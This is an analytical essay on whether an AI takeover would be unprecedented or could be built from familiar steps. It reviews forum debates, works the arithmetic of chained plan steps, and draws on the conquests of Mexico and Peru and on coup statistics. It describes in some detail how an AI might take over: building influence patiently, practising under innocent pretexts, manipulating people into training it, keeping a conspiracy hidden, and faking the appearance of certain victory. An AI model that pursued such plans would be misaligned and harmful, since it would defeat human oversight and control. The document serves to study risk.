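# Would an AI takeover be unprecedented, or a chain of familiar steps?

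## The question, the two answers and the arithmetic of chained steps

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over a state, or the whole world, against the will of the people living there. Such takeovers have appeared in science fiction for about a century, and since the early 2000s philosophers and computer scientists have treated the possibility as a risk worth estimating. Most of their debate is about whether an AI would want to take over, and a smaller part is about whether it could. Anyone who plans to seize power has to predict the results of each move, and people mostly learn to predict things by having seen something similar before. Nobody has ever ruled the world, and no AI has ruled even a town, which raises the question of where the planner's knowledge would come from.

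Some writers argue that an AI attempting a takeover would have to act where no data exist, so its predictions would fail and the attempt would fail too. Others argue that a takeover could consist of steps that people already understand well, such as persuading an official, breaking into a network or running a company, and that the overall result would then stay predictable. A takeover-scale action is any action, or connected series of actions, that would give an AI or a small group lasting control over a state or the world. Small groups of people have attempted many such actions in single countries, so the dispute applies to people as well as AI.

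### Backflips and conspiracies

The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, gave the sceptical answer in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website that hosts much of this debate. Titotal had predicted that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) would be a buggy mess, and argued that training removes only the faults that show up in training. An AI that had read every manual on backflips would still fall over if it tried one in a robot body. Titotal used the phrase "backflip steps" for the parts of a takeover plan that an AI must carry out without enough data to perfect them. The example was large-scale secrecy. No training set exists for running a hidden worldwide conspiracy, so the AI would make mistakes, and it would lose if people found it out before it was ready.

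The number of these unpractised steps in a plan depends on how its skills can be learned. Programs went from beating good Go players to beating the best one within months, because a program can practise Go by playing against itself an unlimited number of times. Driving took far longer, because freak events matter on the road and it takes time in the real world to gain experience of them. Titotal expected most of the work of a takeover to resemble driving.

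One commenter accepted the backflip example but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. The commenter relied on Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, which argues that if companies race to train ever stronger models on human feedback, a takeover is the likely result unless they make specific efforts to prevent it. The commenter reasoned that such training rewards an accurate picture of the world, including the AI's own weaknesses. An AI that expected to fail at backflips would choose a plan without them, or would practice first under some innocent pretext, perhaps by manipulating a person into training it. It could gather money and influence slowly and leave the risky moves until it had improved.

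Titotal granted that the slow route was far more plausible than a sudden technological coup, but still thought early AGI was doomed to fail at it, because it has many steps and depends on many people, who are hard to predict. The commenter finally replied that a patient AI could wait, which assumes that delay wouldn't ruin its chances. An AI may also need fewer skills than either of them supposed, since being bad at a task doesn't matter if its plan doesn't require that task. A contributor to the discussion in *Can the AI afford to wait* suspects that the least capable AI able to take over might still be below human level at many mental tasks and superhuman at others.

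In a later essay, *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom*, titotal restated the objection in terms of computation, arguing that all plans for world domination involve "incomputable steps". Some problems are out of reach because the calculation grows too fast. An exact quantum-mechanical simulation of even a few atoms can need more memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists use approximations and check them by experiment. Other problems, such as guessing a stranger's password on the first attempt from a chat log, require missing information that more intelligence can't supply. Trial and error might supply it, but that takes time and produces visible failures, which someone may be watching for.

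A reader of that essay answered that companies will train AI systems in most of the relevant skills for ordinary commercial reasons. They want systems that can plan strategically, persuade people, handle cybersecurity and run large organisations. Running a multinational corporation has a lot in common with taking control of people, so relevant training data exist. This reply seriously weakens the claim that an AI would lack the individual skills. It is less effective against the conspiracy example, because a corporation does not have to hide its purpose from every government at once.

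### One try, for whom?

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes the fullest case for the dangers of novelty, although Eliezer Yudkowsky himself expects a misaligned superintelligence to win. He argues that people must align an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning give it goals compatible with their survival, and that if they fail they will not be alive to try again. Two parts of his argument are general enough to apply to any planner.

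Engineers can test every component, know the physics and draw on earlier projects, but the assembled system will still meet conditions that no test reproduced, as NASA learned when it lost the Mars Observer probe. In Yudkowsky's account, the tests brought the mission close to success, but not close enough.

The other concerns the step from parts to wholes, and its example is the Maginot Line. From 1929 France built a chain of forts along its borders, based on what the First World War seemed to have taught. The planners left gaps on purpose, because they reckoned that an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through faster, under air cover, and France fell. Yudkowsky then imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that the country has only one try, since French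 soldiers will meet German soldiers in hundreds of clashes and losing any one of them would matter little. This is a fallacy of composition, because being able to recover from each part's failure does not mean being able to recover from the failure of the whole. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times and still has only one chance to survive as a company.

By 2024, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, had already examined the older slogan that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Carlsmith tied the phrase to the first moment at which AIs hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they would succeed in taking control if they tried. But critical tries are common. Every sip from a new bottle of water is one, because the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because it almost certainly isn't. People also sometimes get complicated things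 right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working up through safer tasks that are similar enough to teach them what they need. So the claim that failure would be final is separate from the claim that nobody can learn enough beforehand, and the slogan's force depends mostly on the second claim.

Yudkowsky does defend it, arguing that a safe test differs from the real thing because it is safe. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether to trust them with a billion, since a clever thief would return the ten. Several commenters under the essay replied that this leaves open how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. Everyone agrees that something does, but they disagree about how much, and historical analogies cannot settle that.

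The argument from having only one try might also count against an AI's own plan. Another commenter noted that in every war the attacker and the defender both get one shot, and that Germany's plan for getting past the Maginot Line worked. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers failure merely from having one try, because in a contest one side's failure is usually the other side's success. An army can win despite its mistakes if the enemy makes more, whereas a space probe has no opponent whose mistakes could help it. A single round also gives the weaker side a better chance than a longer match would. If the stronger player wins any one game with probability 0.7, it wins a best-of-five match with probability of about 0.84, so the underdog should prefer to play once.

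Preparation also matters, because an event can be unprecedented for one side only. A reader who knew the military history gave the example of Eben-Emael, a Belgian fortress whose guns covered a bridge the Germans needed in 1940. The Germans developed a portable explosive that could break its bunkers and trained glider troops to land there by surprise. The attackers had practised this method, but it was new to the defenders.

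The two general parts of Yudkowsky's case also apply to an AI. A thousand successful small deceptions would not show that a large one will succeed, and an attempt that ended in the AI's deletion would be a one-shot action for that AI, meaning one it could not retry after failing. Other parts do not apply so easily. Yudkowsky stresses how poorly people understand what goes on inside AI systems, whereas an AI planning against people can draw on a huge written record of how people behave. He also holds that good engineers succeed partly by refusing projects that are not "ludicrously" easy for them. This is very nearly the reply to titotal that a competent AI would attempt a takeover only when it had found an easy one.

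The Ardennes example exposes a weakness in that reply. The French command knew about the gap and had studied it, but its numerical estimate was wrong. An AI may likewise avoid the steps it knows it cannot perform and still attempt one that it wrongly believes it can.

### When is an event unprecedented?

Whether an event is unprecedented depends on how detailed the description is. Every event is new if described in enough detail, but almost none is if described broadly enough. The campaign of 1940, for example, was another German invasion of France, after those of 1870 and 1914. Descriptions at either extreme are correct but don't help a planner much.

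A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposes treating "first try" as a matter of degree. The scale runs from the first rocket to reach orbit, when nothing had previously left the atmosphere, to a capsule that carries different astronauts but is identical to ten that have already taken crews to the space station and back. Both flights are new in some way, but only the first rocket's new features affect whether the flight succeeds.

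The useful quantity is therefore model error, the gap between what a planner predicts and what happens. Model error tends to stay small within a regime, a range of conditions in which the same causes keep producing the same effects, and it can jump when a plan leaves that regime. A precedent here means an earlier event similar enough in its causes to inform a prediction. The First World War failed this test for the builders of the Maginot Line, despite its resemblance to the war that followed. Events that look different can still pass the test. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued this against Yudkowsky, using the example that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

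In another exchange, Yudkowsky supposed that about two dozen things would change between conditions in which people survive an AI's failure and conditions in which they don't. Half would show earlier signs, people would think of six more, and the other six would take them by surprise. Shlegeris doubted that machine learning changes in so many abrupt ways at once. Neither had measurements, but they were at least disagreeing about the right questions, namely which differences matter and how many of them go unnoticed.

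Much also depends on whether every workable takeover plan must contain at least one step outside the regimes the planner knows, or whether only most plans do. The second, weaker claim is easy to believe, since most schemes for world domination that anyone could write down would surely contain several such steps. But an AI would need only one good plan, and planners search for good plans by discarding bad ones. Titotal's examples support the weaker claim, while titotal asserts something close to the stronger one, at least for early systems. Anyone arguing the other side has to produce a plan made entirely of familiar steps, not just say that nobody has ruled one out, and show that the steps remain familiar when an actor takes them together.

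An unprecedented result can also come from familiar steps. A runner who breaks the marathon record finishes faster than anyone has before, with strides much like those of the previous week.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

Breaking a plan into steps that someone can study or try separately is decomposition, and the appeal to familiar steps depends on it. Suppose that a plan has *n* steps and needs all of them. Chain success, the probability that every step succeeds, is then

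P(all) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(*n* | 1, 2, …, *n* − 1)

where the upright bar means "given that". The third factor, for instance, is the chance that step 3 works once steps 1 and 2 have worked. The equation holds for any plan whatever and assumes nothing about independence. The assumption enters when a planner fills in the factors with success rates measured one step at a time. An intruder may get through a certain kind of login 95 times in 100 on a quiet network. After an earlier step has put the administrators on alert, the rate could be much lower, and after an earlier step has won over one of the administrators it could be higher. Such a change in one step's chances, caused by the other steps having been taken, is an interaction between steps. The whole is predictable from the parts only if the conditional probabilities in the equation match the ones measured separately.

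Some figures for a plan of twenty steps give a sense of the sizes involved.

| Assumption about the twenty steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Each succeeds with probability 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Each succeeds with probability 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Each has probability 0.95 and allows one harmless retry | 0.95 |
| Nineteen have probability 0.95, one really has 0.3 | 0.11 |
| All share one unknown reliability, 0.99 or 0.91 with equal chance | 0.48 on average |

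Raising each step's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the chance that the whole chain succeeds, though the difference is small for any single step. The higher reliability is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that a step works at least 99 times in 100, a planner would need to see about 300 successes in a row under the same conditions, compared with about 60 for 95 times in 100. Few steps in a seizure of power allow 300 trials, although some digital ones might.

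A harmless retry helps even more than the better skill. If each attempt at a step has a 0.95 probability of success, two attempts both fail only one time in 400. But if the first failure alerts an opponent or uses up something scarce, the second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first, and the 0.95 in the table no longer applies to it.

The row with the single bad step puts numbers on titotal's backflip. A planner who assumed a 0.95 chance for every step would forecast a 0.36 chance of overall success, when the actual chance was 0.11. That is a large error, but one chance in nine is far from "doomed". If three steps had a 0.3 chance each, the whole chain's chance would fall to about 1%. So the sceptical conclusion requires several unpractised steps, or one that is close to hopeless, and it matters a good deal which of these cases titotal's conspiracy would be.

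In the last row reliability again averages 0.95, but it is unknown and the same for every step, as it might be if all the steps depended on one AI's understanding of people. The average chance of completing all twenty steps rises from 0.36 to 0.48, but the forecast is far less certain, because the true chance is either 0.82 or 0.15 and the planner does not know which. Early results also help predict later ones. After ten successes the chance of completing the other ten is about 0.75, against 0.60 if the steps were independent at 0.95 each. An AI in that position would have some reason to grow more confident with each success, and so would the people watching it. Titotal makes a related point about the danger as a whole, that whether an AI wants a takeover and whether it could manage one may be correlated, so nobody can simply multiply the two probabilities.

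The same multiplication can count against people. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out that if humanity faces two independent critical tries, each with one chance in three of failing, the chance of at least one failure is five in nine. Which side needs every step to succeed depends on how the defence works. An AI must get past every safeguard if any one of them is enough to stop it, but if the defence fails whenever a single safeguard does, the defenders are the ones who must succeed at every step.

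### When results carry over from one setting to another

The parts of a system can be treated almost separately when it is what Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called "nearly decomposable" in a 1962 essay on the architecture of complexity. The components of such a system interact strongly inside themselves and weakly with each other. Over a short period each behaves almost independently, and over a longer one the others affect it only in aggregate. In Simon's parable, two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. One must start again after every interruption, while the other builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts and loses only the one in hand. If each part carries a 1% risk of interruption, the first finishes about one attempt in 23,000, and the second completes about nine sub-assemblies in ten. A conspirator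 is like the second watchmaker if earlier gains survive a setback, and like the first if exposure at any point undoes everything, however routine each step may be.

Sometimes a planner has evidence from one setting and must act in another where no experiment is possible. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) formalised this problem in *External Validity*. They define transportability as a licence to apply causal effects learned by experiment to a new population that researchers can only observe. Their method starts with a diagram of what causes what, marked wherever the two populations may differ. A procedure then determines whether the experimental result can be transferred and which further observations that would require. For example, a doctor in New York may want to use the result of a drug trial in Los Angeles. If the cities differ only in age distribution, the doctor can take the effect measured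 in each age group and weight it by New York's ages. If they also differ in some unmeasured factor that changes how the drug works, the transfer may be impossible. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether "commonalities override differences".

This counts against the most sweeping version of the sceptical answer. Prediction can be possible without experiments in the target setting, provided the planner knows where the settings differ. But the planner must know enough to draw the diagram correctly, and the mathematics does not correct for a missing mark. The French command's mistake was its assumption about how terrain slows an army.

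Unlike drugs and terrain, people can change their behaviour when they notice a plan. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical regularities in an economy cannot be relied on to guide a new policy, because they reflect how people behaved under the old one. If firms and workers notice that a government is trading higher inflation for lower unemployment, they will change their prices and wage demands, and the trade-off that the government had measured disappears. An AI that had studied people closely would face much the same problem. Nearly all its evidence would describe people who did not suspect a takeover. Once they did suspect one, they might disconnect machines, stop trusting messages or refuse orders, and the old success rates would no longer apply. The harm to the plan would depend on when people noticed and whether they could still do anything about it. A plan that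 stayed hidden until the end might escape the problem, but it would rely on the conspiracy itself, which is the step titotal identified as unpractised.

### Four questions for a precedent

A past conquest, coup or space mission is relevant to the dispute only if it helps us estimate a factor in the equation.

1. Had each step been done before? The answer has to concern the causes at work in the step. A familiar name for it is not enough.

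2. Could the actor rehearse the steps, or better the whole plan, under conditions close to the real ones? Rehearsal can reveal interactions that separate practice misses, and it can happen in secret, as it did before Eben-Emael.

3. Did anyone respond to the plan? Nature does not change its behaviour on learning of a rocket launch, but a garrison or a government may.

4. Could the actor notice an error and repair it in time? A plan with harmless retries can survive mediocre predictions. Without them the first bad estimate may be the last, even when the other nineteen were right.

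## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. A little over two years later he and his local allies took Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire and a city of perhaps 200,000 people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in Peru with 168 men and captured its ruler, Atahualpa, on the day the two first met.

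Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses both campaigns to argue that an AI takeover is less far-fetched than many people suppose. It adds a third, in which the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean from 1506 onwards. Kokotajlo disputes the assumption that nobody can take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. The three commanders had a tiny share of the world's resources, their weapons and diplomacy were only somewhat better than their opponents', and they knew little about the places they attacked. They also fought their own side. Cortés sailed in defiance of his superiors, and Pizarro ended up in a civil war with other Spaniards.

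Kokotajlo did not think equipment alone explained the conquests. He doubted that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He guessed that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning gained from experience. Spaniards had been invading unfamiliar societies for decades, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process that starts small, with each victory bringing in allies for the next fight.

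If that guess is right, the conquerors knew a good deal about conquering, even though they knew little about Mexico and Peru. Their campaigns would then support the case for familiar steps more than the case for bold improvisation, though how strongly depends on the step.

### Landing and finding allies

Cortés had lived in the Caribbean since 1504 and had helped conquer Cuba. Two other Spanish expeditions had explored the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518. Spain also had earlier experience in the Canary Islands, off Africa. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent histories, one of which calls the islands "a site for experimental conquest and colonization". Pizarro was even better prepared. He had spent more than twenty years in the Americas, and his voyage of conquest was his third down the Pacific coast of South America since 1524.

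According to the historian Matthew Restall, whose work Tradii summarises in *Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, dozens of earlier conquistadors had set the routine for a Spanish captain once ashore: find an interpreter, learn about the country from its inhabitants and exploit their rivalries. Cortés did all of this in Mexico, but he had practised it only on much smaller societies, because no Caribbean island had contained an empire of several million people.

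Finding allies also depended on what the allies wanted. The Tlaxcalans, independent enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés before they joined him in September 1519. Stefan Rinke, another of the historians in Dyck's review, argues that they and the Totonacs of the coast used the Spaniards to pursue their own political goals. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often initiated the alliances and the Spaniards accepted them. Cortés could reasonably expect to find rivalries somewhere, but he could not have known that a state strong enough to shelter a defeated army would take his side.

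The Spanish had an even better opportunity in Peru, because two sons of the previous Inca had just fought a war over the succession. Pizarro learned of the war from coastal lords and Inca messengers before he reached the highlands, and he courted several would-be rulers at once.

### Did Pizarro copy Cortés?

According to the usual story, Cortés took the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage soon after entering Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and governed through him, and Pizarro later did the same with Atahualpa. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro learned from Cortés, since the two strategies look so similar. The dates make this possible, because printers in Seville published Cortés's account in 1522, and Pizarro, who could not read, could have heard the story from veterans.

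Historians disagree about whether Cortés seized Moctezuma in the way he claimed. Restall (2020) holds that the Spaniards did not put Moctezuma in chains until May or even June 1520, when open war had begun. *Surrender, coexistence and death in Tenochtitlán*, a review of Spanish and indigenous sources, finds that they describe a pact rather than an ordinary arrest. A reviewer of Restall's work for the history site Not Even Past goes further and portrays Moctezuma as a host who kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities. If that is close to the truth, Pizarro may have copied a method that Cortés had partly made up in his written account.

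Taking a ruler hostage was already an established tactic in 1532, whether or not Pizarro had Moctezuma in mind. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019) points out that Iberian knights had a long tradition of capturing nobles for ransom, which Pizarro's men knew from ballads about El Cid. Spanish forces had captured the king of France at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII surrendered to Habsburg soldiers in 1527. Both captives bought their freedom with money and political concessions. A few years after Cajamarca, Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada seized and tortured enemy chiefs during his invasion of highland Colombia.

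While one party of Spaniards visited Atahualpa's camp with gifts and offers of military help, the rest prepared an ambush in the town square of Cajamarca, placing guns on a platform and hiding horsemen in the surrounding buildings. They waited all night and all the next day, and one witness remembered men wetting themselves in fear. Atahualpa had offered the visitors maize beer, which to the Incas signified that they were his subjects. He left his veterans behind and came with an unarmed bodyguard to confirm the relationship. Pizarro gained more from Atahualpa's failure to imagine what the Spaniards might do than from any accurate forecast of his own.

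Even then, according to Covey, the Spaniards did not think they had conquered an empire. They knew Atahualpa was not the legitimate Inca. They collected a ransom of gold and silver, accused him of plotting an attack, executed him on weak evidence and installed a prince the Inca nobility would accept. Pizarro had a method for capturing a ruler but seems to have improvised afterwards.

### The flight from Tenochtitlan

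The Spaniards' experience in the Caribbean had not prepared them to hold a huge island city whose inhabitants could cut the causeways. For some months they lived there in an uneasy peace. In the spring of 1520, Cortés learned that an army twice the size of his own had landed on the coast. The governor of Cuba had sent it, under Pánfilo de Narváez, to arrest him. Cortés left about 200 men in the city, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and took most of Narváez's soldiers into his own force.

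That was brilliant improvisation, but it nearly destroyed Cortés. In his absence Pedro de Alvarado, the officer in charge of the garrison, attacked Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose in revolt. Cortés marched back into the city, and the Aztecs besieged him as well. The people no longer obeyed Moctezuma, so the Spaniards could not control them through him. He died in the last days of June, and accounts of how he died conflict. About a day later, on what Spanish tradition calls the Sad Night, the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans tried to slip out of the city, and the Aztecs caught them on the causeway.

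Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, estimates that around two-thirds of the Spanish invaders died over the course of the war. Kokotajlo also accepts that the Spaniards were nearly destroyed several times. These facts don't fit the idea that Cortés foresaw the consequences of his moves. He survived because Tlaxcala took in his surviving troops when it could have killed them, and because new men and supplies kept arriving from the Caribbean.

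Cortés then changed his plan and returned in 1521 to besiege the city, using 13 boats to control the lake around it. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two armies were therefore roughly similar in size, and about one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. Describing this as 500 men beating an empire leaves out nearly everyone who fought. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summarizes his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war among native peoples.

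In Peru the dangerous revolt came later, in 1536, when Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and besieged them in Cuzco. His forces wiped out four columns of reinforcements but could not retake the city. The Incas were also learning, and Covey gives examples of them capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. An independent Inca state held out until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

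### How much of the work did disease do?

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause of the conquests, which was disease. The invaders carried smallpox and other diseases to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Barnett followed Jared Diamond's account, in which smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlements and reached Peru before the invaders did. It killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac around 1526 and then his chosen heir, which led to the war between Atahualpa and his brother. Barnett cited estimates that 60 to 90% of the Inca population died within a few years. He also pointed to Africa, where people did have immunity and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine to protect them from malaria. He concluded that, if disease was the main cause, the conquests mostly show the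 danger of an AI that can engineer a pandemic and are weak evidence about what a small advantage in strategy can do.

Kokotajlo's main answer was that if disease removed 90% of the defenders' strength, the claim that a small force can take a region 10,000 times its size should be reduced to 1,000 times, which would still be startling. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command, harvests and administration collapse too. A reader suggested that Barnett's position implied a loss of at least 99.9% of the society's power, and Kokotajlo accepted this as a fair account of their disagreement.

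He also noted that smallpox reached Mexico with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, so it played no part in the landing, the first alliances or the entry into Tenochtitlan, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He thought the first epidemics killed closer to half the population than nine-tenths. He predicted, without checking, that no cases would be found of small bands of outsiders seizing European states after the Black Death. The comparison is imperfect because plague killed invaders and defenders alike, while most Spaniards in Mexico had little to fear from smallpox.

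Kokotajlo meant the case of Albuquerque to settle whether a small force could win without an epidemic, since none helped the Portuguese. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Barnett answered that taking ports is very different from taking civilisations, and that history contains many successful campaigns. The Portuguese also had ships that could sail against the monsoon winds and more than a century of practice at capturing harbours and building forts along the African coast. When a landing failed, they could often leave by sea and try again. Albuquerque first took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and recaptured it that November. Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, since Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515. His career shows that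 a small force could win without an epidemic, but it is weak evidence about whether Cortés or Pizarro could have.

At first Kokotajlo claimed only that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he dropped the caveat after reading three long histories. Professional historians do not clearly support either man. The books in Dyck's review play down both disease and technology and treat local politics as central, while Restall wants historians to give epidemics and indigenous disunity a more central role than they used to. A textbook account, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, credits smallpox as much as military strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlan.

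Looking at how disease affected each step resolves much of the disagreement. In Mexico, Kokotajlo is right about everything up to the flight. After it, smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor and many defenders before the siege, which improved the odds of a step that had already failed once. Barnett's case is stronger for Peru if he is right about what killed Huayna Capac, because the epidemic would then have created the divided empire that Pizarro found. His case may be stronger still for the later period, when the Spaniards broke their promises to their allies and dominated them. Kokotajlo himself suggests that disease may have made this possible. Lasting control is part of what makes an action takeover-scale, so disease, which the Spaniards did not plan, may have contributed most to the most important part of the conquest.

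### The expeditions that failed

Three famous successes are poor evidence of how often such ventures succeed. Kokotajlo denied cherry-picking them. He had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a third conqueror of the same kind must exist, then looked and found Albuquerque. But a search for successful conquerors could not have turned up a failed one. Asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that "a half dozen to a dozen" parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

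Some of the names come from histories of the period, including a Macmillan textbook, *The Western Invasion* and *Los conquistadores* (Restall and Fernández-Armesto, 2013).

| Expedition | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ponce de León, 1521 | Florida | Died after a battle with the Calusa |
| Vázquez de Ayllón, 1526 | Coast of Georgia | Sickness and local attacks ended the settlement |
| Narváez, 1528 | Florida and the Gulf coast | Lost contact with his ships; wrecked off Texas |
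| Alvarado, 1534–35 | Quito | Crossed the Andes in snow; found a rival already there |
| Jiménez de Quesada, 1536–39 | Highland Colombia | Succeeded, after three-quarters of his Spaniards had died on the way |
| De Soto, 1539–42 | South-eastern North America | Found no rich empire; died by the Mississippi |
| Luna, late 1550s | Florida | Hurricane sank most of the ships |
| Three ventures, 1560–63 | Florida | All failed |
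| Jiménez de Quesada, 1569–72 | Colombia | Nearly 500 Spaniards and 1,500 indigenous people died |

With Cortés and Pizarro added, three of these thirteen expeditions succeeded, or 23%. Comparing the two great conquests with Kokotajlo's guess gives 14 to 25%. These figures show that failure was common even among experienced men, but they aren't true success rates, because textbooks focus on dramatic failures, the table omits campaigns in places such as Guatemala and Chile, and nobody seems to have counted every expedition under one definition of success.

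Kokotajlo could fairly reply that most of these parties found no empire to conquer, and that the Spaniards beat both of the large ones they found. But that doesn't explain why much smaller societies defeated other Spanish parties. An empire had a ruler to seize, resentful subjects to recruit and stores of food that an army could live on. In Florida, hunger and scattered enemies wore the invaders down. Failures also made later attempts harder. When the priest Luis Cáncer tried to found a mission in Florida in 1549, the Timucua, still angry about Narváez and de Soto, killed him.

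The conquistadors' own records obscure much of this. Every conquistador had to send the king reports of his services, called proofs of merit, in the hope of offices and pensions. Restall and Fernández-Armesto describe how these reports inflated individual deeds and left out African and indigenous fighters. Cortés's letters likewise give the impression that he was always in control and went "from victory to victory", as a Spanish-language essay in Letras Libres (2019) puts it. These sources exaggerate the conquerors' foresight as well as their success, so Kokotajlo's belief in their unusual cunning rests partly on accounts they gave to win rewards.

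Three of the men who failed had been close to the great conquests. Narváez had fought Cortés in Mexico, Alvarado had been one of Cortés's captains, and Hernando de Soto had grown rich serving under Pizarro. De Soto set out to find another Peru with more than 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He knew the method well and seized chiefs as hostages along the way, but none of his captives in North America had an empire that would obey their orders. Pizarro's practice carried over to Peru because conditions there were similar enough to those in Mexico.

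Cortés had no earlier conquest of a mainland empire to learn from. He had precedents only for the separate steps, and he nearly died learning to combine them. An AI making the first attempt at a takeover would be in his position. Kokotajlo acknowledges that presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefits as experience. The conquests give that suggestion little support, because Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' advantage in cunning to practice and doubts that innate talent could explain it.

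## Coups since 1950

Political scientists have been counting coups for decades, whereas nobody has a full count of the conquistadors' expeditions. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's sitting leader. An attempt counts even if nobody dies, and it succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and Regimes*, which uses Powell and Thyne's list as it stood in October 2024, gives 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Bolivia had 23 attempts, of which 11 succeeded.

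Other researchers get similar results. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) compared their list of coups with five others. Success rates across the lists range from 40% to 51%, and the rate in Powell and Thyne's list is just under 50% for the years up to 2017. The lists differ more in individual events than in totals. Albrecht and colleagues left out 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups and added 37 that Powell and Thyne had not included.

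Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau in November. An attempt in Benin failed that December after Nigeria sent aircraft to help the government. On 29 August 2026 soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that state television went off air for just over an hour, and that the presidential guard drove the attackers back and retook an air base with Russian help. Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded that guard when he seized power in 2023. Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt provisionally and have announced "substantial revisions" to their data, so the totals will change.

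A success rate of one half is hard to reconcile with the idea that such plans are doomed. A coup is a one-shot action for its leaders, since failure often means prison or death, and they can't rehearse it openly. If a coup had ten necessary steps, each would have to succeed about 93% of the time for half of all attempts to succeed. But seven days in office is a low bar for success, and a coup is takeover-scale only if the control lasts.

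### Officers back the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail. Singh compiled a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed Ghanaian officers who had taken part in coups or resisted them. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes two older theories that Singh rejects, one treating a coup as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side and the other as an election among people with guns. Most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, and that they wanted to be on the winning side for their own sake and their soldiers'.

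Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Suppose that two colonels each command half of a garrison and both prefer the government. Each values the outcome at 2 if both stay loyal and at 1 if both join the rebels. If they split, their men will shoot at each other, which each values at −5. A colonel who thinks the other will join the rebels with probability *q* compares

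joining: *q* − 5(1 − *q*)

staying loyal: −5*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

Each colonel does better by joining the coup if the probability *q* that the other joins is above 7/13, or about 0.54. So both may desert a government they both prefer, because each thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to join.

The decisive step is therefore to make victory look certain, and many familiar features of coups do this. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army has already joined them. Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, describes another technique from Singh's book in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan (2025). The plotters call the senior commanders together and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Each commander thinks the others may have agreed, so nobody objects, and they all go along with it. Davidson argues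 that a tenth of an army can win this way if the rest never find out how many of them oppose the coup.

Rank matters for the same reason. Singh divides coups into those from the top of the army, usually led by generals, those from the middle, led by majors and colonels, and those from the bottom, led by captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers. Coups led by higher ranks succeed more often. Albrecht and colleagues reach a similar result after sorting plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite. This is hard to explain with the battle theory, because colonels command the fighting units. Generals have fewer soldiers directly under them, but they can call other officers to a meeting.

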